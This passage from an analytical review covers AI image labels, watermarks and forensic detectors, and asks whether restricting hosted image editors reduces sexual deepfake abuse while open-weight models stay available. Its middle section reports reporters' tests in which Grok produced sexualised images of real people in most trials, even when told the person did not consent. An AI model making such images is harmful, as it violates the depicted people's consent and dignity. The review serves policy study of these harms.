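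where $H$ is the share of true claims that a person accepts, $F$ the share of false claims that the person accepts, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell the difference accepts both equally often and scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, that is a fall from about 59% right to 58%. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it goes in the wrong direction.

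About three quarters of the people who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. In the group where every AI picture had a correct label, 67% wrongly believed they had noticed AI pictures without one.

### When labels are patchy

The results from Pawelczyk and colleagues make it possible to estimate how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling does any good. On their scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by 0.091, while seeing labels elsewhere raised that of unlabelled pictures by 0.019. If a platform labels a share $p$ of the fakes, the average change in how authentic the fakes seem is

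$$\Delta=-0.091\,p+0.019\,(1-p)$$

The average change is zero when $p$ is about 17%. At the 67% that LinkedIn and Pinterest achieved, the fakes would lose about 0.055. At Instagram's 14%, they would gain about 0.003, so the labels would achieve nothing.

The estimate is rough. For unlabelled AI pictures alone, the gain was 0.011 and could have been chance, which would lower the break-even point to about 11%. The effect was clearer for genuine photographs, where more trust is welcome. It would probably be weaker on a platform where people rarely see labels. But a platform that labels few fakes is unlikely to benefit much, and people may be slightly less suspicious of unlabelled fakes than before.

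These experiments leave open how well labels work on edited photographs. A viewer who has learned that most labelled pictures are harmless, like the one of the shopkeeper's recoloured coat, may ignore the same label on the picture of the crocodile at Pandan Reservoir. A label that outlined the crocodile would be far more informative. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on labels, notes that less is known about labels tied to the altered part of a picture. It also cites evidence that readers were more accepting of AI-made news pictures when the explanation was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money, so it may be worth adding a reason to the label too.

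### When everyone knows the picture is fake

A label works by correcting a mistaken belief. A boy who receives a labelled fake nude of a classmate learns that she never posed for it, but he has still seen it and can save it, laugh at it and send it on. If viewers already know an app made the picture, as many who saw Grok's public edits of Julie Yukari did, the label adds no information.

Even for beliefs, a warning leaves part of the damage in place. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video in which an invented official admitted taking a bribe. Viewers then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In their second experiment, the average was −0.29 for people whose version had noise over the confession, 2.14 for those who saw the fake without a warning,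 and 0.62 for those told beforehand that it was fake. The share of the video's effect that survived the warning was therefore

$$\frac{0.62-(-0.29)}{2.14-(-0.29)}\approx 37\%$$

The fake influenced even people who said they believed the warning. The groups had only 34 to 48 members, and because the official was fictional, some viewers may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. But the finding has some support. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a separate study in which fake videos reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

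Neither study used sexual images, so they are only indirect evidence about victims like Yukari, and they probably understate the problem. Viewers of the bribery video were judging whether an official had committed a crime, so they had a good reason to disregard the video once they knew it was fake. Viewers of a humiliating picture don't have that reason, because the picture doesn't make a factual claim they could reject.

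Marks could still help these victims if platforms used them to remove pictures rather than label them. A platform that found both an AI watermark and nudity in an upload could hold the picture back and ask for evidence of consent. The mark might also show which company's editor made the picture, which would help a regulator or a victim's lawyer. Both uses work only if the abuser chose a tool that marks its output.

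The bribery experiments also tested false warnings, which forged marks can produce. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that a genuine recording of the confession was fake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A similar test in their third experiment, with a different story, produced a smaller fall that could have been due to chance. If the larger effect is typical, a politician would gain a good deal from getting a false AI label onto a real photograph.

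### Forensic detectors

If a picture has no mark, the remaining software option is a forensic detector. Developers train it on real and AI-made pictures to detect differences in noise, texture or how neighbouring pixels vary together. According to Fritz, many detectors are 80% to 99% accurate under controlled conditions, when the test pictures are similar to the training pictures.

Detectors are less accurate on fakes made with methods they weren't trained on, according to a 2024 assessment by the US Government Accountability Office that Fritz cites. Fritz adds that blurry or small pictures are harder to analyse. Changes too slight for people to see may also mislead a detector. New editors now appear every few months, so a detector may be out of date soon after its release. The study gives no figure for the fall in accuracy.

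It also gives no accuracy for small local edits, such as a changed total on a receipt. A simple model shows why they should be difficult. Divide a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 square patches, and suppose that the detector gives each patch a score. Scores for real patches average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for AI-made patches average 0.5 with the same spread. The average over $n$ independent patches has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so for the whole picture it is $1/32$, or about 0.03. The distance from a real picture, in standard errors, is then

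$$\frac{0.5}{1/32}=16\ \text{(all patches AI-made)},\qquad \frac{0.5\times 20/1024}{1/32}\approx 0.3\ \text{(20 patches AI-made)}$$

The wholly generated picture is unmistakable, but the one with a 20-patch edit, about 2% of its area, looks the same as an untouched picture. A detector that examined only those 20 patches would do better, at about 2.2 standard errors, but the location of the edit isn't known in advance. If the detector searches the whole picture, some unedited patches will look suspicious by chance.

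Real editors may leave more evidence than this, because many subtly redraw the whole picture. A detector could then recognise that an AI editor had altered the photograph, but not whether the editor had added the crocodile or made a harmless change of colour. This may partly explain why the tools used by Singapore's water agency gave inconclusive results, though the agency has not published details.

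False alarms are a further problem when fakes are rare. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 claim photographs, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of fake photographs and 95% of genuine ones. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine photographs, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. The insurer could use those alarms to decide which cars to inspect, but it would be wrong to refuse claims because of them. Fritz recommends checking for a watermark and a signed record before using a detector, and treating the detector's result as a reason for human review.

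### Following the same pictures to the end

A better test would follow edited photographs, not generated ones, from the editor to social media feeds. Researchers could make several thousand harmless but false edits with the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and other hosted editors, then have volunteers save, crop, screenshot and repost them as people normally do. After each step, they would check whether the signed record and the watermark were still readable, using a false-alarm rate low enough for a large platform. They should also run some pictures through a second editor that adds no mark.

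To measure how labels affect viewers, a platform would need to assign them at random. Some users would see no label, some a general AI label and some a label pointing to the altered part. The platform would then count what each group actually shared. The test would need to include true stories and genuine photographs, or it would miss the side effects that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. To detect an improvement from 82.1% to 84.9% in rejecting false claims, each group would need about 2,750 independent judgements, which is very few for a large social network.

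The platforms could run this test now, and outside researchers can't do the viewer part without them. If the marks usually disappear after two or three reposts, better wording on the labels will make little difference, and the effort should go into making watermarks sturdier and getting platforms to preserve them. If the marks survive but users share the labelled fakes just as often, the platforms themselves would have to use the marks to slow the spread of false pictures.

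## Does restricting the large tools reduce abuse while open models remain?

How much a limit on a popular tool reduces abuse depends on what people do after a refusal. Someone whose request ChatGPT refuses can download an open-weight editor instead. One such editor, Qwen's, refused some requests on Alibaba's servers but none on a private computer.

Supporters of restricting the large tools expect most abusers to give up. They think most are casual users who would type a request on seeing a photograph but wouldn't spend an evening installing software. Sceptics expect abusers to move to tools that nobody controls, so that the restrictions mainly inconvenience honest users and make the abuse harder to see.

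Suppose a limit prevents $R$ fakes on the restricted tool, and people make $D$ extra fakes elsewhere because of it. The real reduction is $R-D$, and the displaced share is

$$d=\frac{D}{R}$$

The value of $d$ is close to 0 if most abusers give up and close to 1 if most move to other tools. Estimating it requires counts from both the restricted tool and the tools they move to, but the evidence from Grok is mostly about $R$ and the evidence from closed websites is mostly about $D$.

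### Grok after the January limits

X's first limit, on January 8, 2026, restricted the @Grok account's image features to paying subscribers. Verified accounts had made only 22% of the images until then, so this limit alone would have cut output by 78% if those accounts had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed. Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images did fall significantly. They found that after X also barred edits into revealing clothing on January 14, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

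The abuse continued at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's public replies over five weeks in February and March and found confirmed cases throughout. On most days these made up a low single-digit percentage of the conversations that included a picture, with one peak slightly above 6%. The researchers did not count all of Grok's pictures, so nobody can turn these percentages into a daily total.

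Their data on users help show whether abusers are casual. Of the 839 users with a confirmed case, 669 had only one, but the other 170 accounted for 56.2% of the cases. A limit that deterred every one-time user and no repeat user would therefore have removed only 44% of the cases. That figure may be too high, because someone with one case in the sample may have made others outside it. On the other hand, people unwilling to pay had presumably already left, so the users in early January were probably more casual than those in the sample.

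Nine reporters also tested the Grok chatbot, which people use in private, for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked it to make photographs of people sexual or humiliating, and sometimes added that the person didn't consent. According to TechStory, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, and in 31 of those 45 the reporters had described the person as especially vulnerable. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests in a later round, and that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. The drop from 82% to 67% could be chance, since its standard error is about 9 percentage points.

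The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of these images. But people it refused didn't need an open-weight model, because the same company's chatbot would usually make the image in private. Restricting the public account probably spared many women from seeing strangers request pictures under their posts, but it may have done much less to prevent the pictures from being made.

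Some of the sexual fakes that Wired found on Grok's website in June may date from before the limits, so the finding is better evidence of poor removal than of continued production. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualised images (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They allege that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

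Even the fall in public pictures may not be the work of the limits. The craze took off with Musk's own bikini picture and might have faded within weeks anyway. In the same fortnight, three countries blocked Grok, several regulators opened investigations, and X threatened to punish users. To separate the limits from everything else, researchers need a comparison group that the other events affected but the limits did not. If $G$ is the weekly number of sexualised edits on Grok and $C$ the number in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

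$$(G_{\text{after}}-G_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

X changed its rules worldwide, so there is no obvious comparison group. It would be easier to check whether the pictures moved to other websites. Grok produced 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour, and the other five leading sites averaged 79 in early January. If a twentieth of Grok's pictures had moved to those sites, they would have gained 335 an hour, which a second count would easily show.

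### After MrDeepFakes closed

One study of a website's closure does have a comparison group. The forum MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025 after a "critical service provider" withdrew. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

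Each forum has sections for sexual fakes and others for ordinary pornography. The researchers combined the ordinary sections into a weighted mix that followed the fakes section as closely as possible before the closure. The mix then served as an estimate of what would have happened without it. For week $t$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\alpha}_t=Y_t-\sum_j w_jY_{jt},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

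where $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the fakes section, $Y_{jt}$ the number in ordinary section $j$, and $w_j$ that section's weight in the mix. To see whether a gap could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected, then ranked the results.

| Section | Average weekly difference in posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
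| Website A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

A given section would rank first out of 27 by chance about 3.7% of the time. 4chan had only ten sections to rank, so even first place there would occur by chance 10% of the time. The 4chan figure covers all posts on the board, but in a sample of 1,000 threads, 86.1% opened with a request for a sexual fake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and users often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

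The study is good evidence that posting did not fall on these forums, but weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the closure caused the rise. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week before the closure, so the researchers had to treat the two events as one. Posting on Website A had also begun to rise in March, before either event.

The rise also looks too large to be explained by migration alone. MrDeepFakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. A post isn't the same thing on every site, and MrDeepFakes was probably busier in its last year than in its first, but something else must still have been adding posts. Better software is a likely cause, because it would have made sections for AI fakes grow faster than ordinary pornography whether or not any site had closed.

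Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts, not visits, so people who only looked at the fakes on MrDeepFakes may have stopped. For visits, they cite research on sex-advertising sites. Two large American ones closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against trafficking, and within months offshore sites had more visitors.

Users may also have had little fear of the new Take It Down Act during the study, whose data end in September 2025. A year later, a court sentenced the first person convicted under the Act to 15 years in prison, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). The law could be a stronger deterrent now than it was then.

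### Seized sites and leftover search results

In June 2026 American authorities seized the domain names of CFake and a related site, the first seizure under the Take It Down Act. French investigators had identified about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, as well as 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run CFake. In September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more sites with sexual fakes of about 1,200 people. Bragg said his office can act against any site accessible from Manhattan, according to Cole.

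Seizing a domain name sends visitors to a police notice, but it doesn't delete the copies that users have saved or stop them from gathering elsewhere. It can still help victims, because a colleague who looks up a woman's name is less likely to come across a fake on an obscure new forum than on a site with 4 million monthly views. That figure is also a useful baseline for judging whether the audience moved. If similar sites together gained about 4 million monthly views after June, it probably did, but if they gained half a million, most of it probably didn't.

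Shultz and colleagues audited the European Parliament in the last days of September, after both seizures. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, and each falls into at least one of five categories.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual picture, live on the site | 8 |
| A page with the member's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool | 22 |
| A live page about the member, with source material or a request for fakes | 11 |
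| A search result whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that had lost its domain, for example to a seizure | 26 |

The rows add up to 104 because many members appear in more than one. Together, the last two rows cover 46 of the 50 members, 17 of whom are in both. The other four had no leftover search results.

The total of 50 is therefore a poor measure of whether closing sites works. When police seize a site that shows a member's picture, she may move from the top row to the bottom one, but she still counts towards the total. The number with live pictures would be a better guide, but it is so small that a fall from eight to five could easily be chance. The audit also can't find fakes in private chats, on sites outside its list or on pages that don't give the person's name.

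### Add-on models of real people

Open-weight models are harder to seize than websites because every user can hold a copy. Many people also use add-on models, small files that teach a large model one thing, such as a particular person's face. The large model stays as it is, and the add-on supplies a correction to its weights:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is a table of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, $B$ might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The add-on then holds 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which makes it quick to copy and easy to repost after a website deletes it.

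In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study for the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on the sharing site Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96% targeted women. Targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar number, 33,804, or 15% of the Civitai files in its survey. Neither study shows how many pictures people made with the models, since one download may lead to thousands of fakes or none.

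Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) followed a 4chan community from June to November that year and saw mentions of models and related files rise briefly in July and August. They suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. But their data begin after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with normal levels before the ban.

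The evidence that deleted files survive is firmer. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, nearly all of them shared through a single public archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

Removing these files would mainly protect famous women, who were the targets of 98.6% of the sexual add-ons trained on one person. But 55.8% of the fakes on the same board showed people who were not celebrities. Training an add-on takes about 20 photographs of the person, while a general editor needs only one, so a pupil with a single picture online is at greater risk from the editor.

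The study also attributed about 42% of the wholly generated images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and two thirds of the videos to another open model. It excluded photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because its detection software often misclassified those as real. The share of undressing edits made with open-weight models could therefore be quite different.

Other findings from these forums support the idea that many would-be abusers depend on easy tools. In the community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for a fake received one in reply. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found a much higher rate, 22.6%, but most requests still went unfilled. Open models were available to everyone who made these requests, yet they asked someone else to make the fakes.

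Some onlookers and requesters do learn to make fakes. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who began in those roles and later posted fakes, and 40 of them had first been in contact with members who teach others. Named users wrote only about 4% of the posts, so the pattern may not hold for the anonymous majority. Before X restricted it, Grok, a hosted tool, made up 12.9% of the mentions of models in this community, slightly more than Stable Diffusion's 11.7%, even though members had ready access to open models.

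### App stores, payment firms, hosts and search engines

Medeiros and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 100 undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores. If a store removes an app, a determined user can look for a website that does the same thing, but a casual user may not bother.

Much of the advertising for undressing apps comes from their customers. On six Reddit forums, about two thirds of the users who mentioned an undressing app also posted a referral link, which can earn them free credits. In October 2025 one of the most popular apps gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to rival apps, so measuring the overall effect would again require counting both the app's losses and its rivals' gains.

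A payment firm could presumably cause similar trouble by refusing to process the purchases. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are doubtful, because earlier research found that sites often switch to cryptocurrency or other sources of income. Many forum users also make fakes for free. Payment controls should therefore work best against commercial apps with casual customers and worst against hobbyists who run their own models.

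Hosting companies can do more, at least against a single site. MrDeepFakes apparently closed after seven years because one supplier withdrew its service. But the site had opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum, and it grew much larger than the forum it replaced. Removing one site may only make room for another unless other hosts refuse the successor too.

The simplest remaining step is for search engines to automatically remove every result from a seized domain, as Shultz and colleagues propose. Almost four months after CFake was seized, Google was still returning results from it for ten members of the European Parliament. Removing such results would cost little and put hardly any lawful speech at risk, because the links no longer work. It would not affect live sites, though, and no search engine, app store or payment firm can stop someone who already has an open model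 at home.

### Minnesota and the schools

Minnesota may offer the best chance to measure displacement. Its ban on undressing tools applied from August 1 until the appeals court suspended it on October 2, and Grok reportedly changed there during that period. xAI should be able to count sexual edits by state, which would give $R$. App stores, search engines and payment firms could supply weekly downloads, searches and purchases for undressing services, which would help to estimate $D$. If use of other services rose in Minnesota in August and fell back in October, with no similar pattern in states without a ban, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The companies would need to release only totals.

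None of those records would include someone running an open-weight model at home, so researchers would also have to ask the people around the victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. That question can't measure a decline, because a student who has heard of one case will keep answering yes. It would be better to ask students only about the past three months, and to repeat the survey several times at the same schools, in places with and without new limits.

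Detecting a fall in the share from 15% to 12% would take about 2,000 pupils in each round, and considerably more if a single case becomes known to a whole school. The survey would miss fakes that their makers never showed to anyone, but it would count the others whichever tool made them. If the number of sexual edits reported by Grok and the undressing apps fell sharply while pupils still heard of as many fakes as before, the abusers would most likely have moved to other tools.
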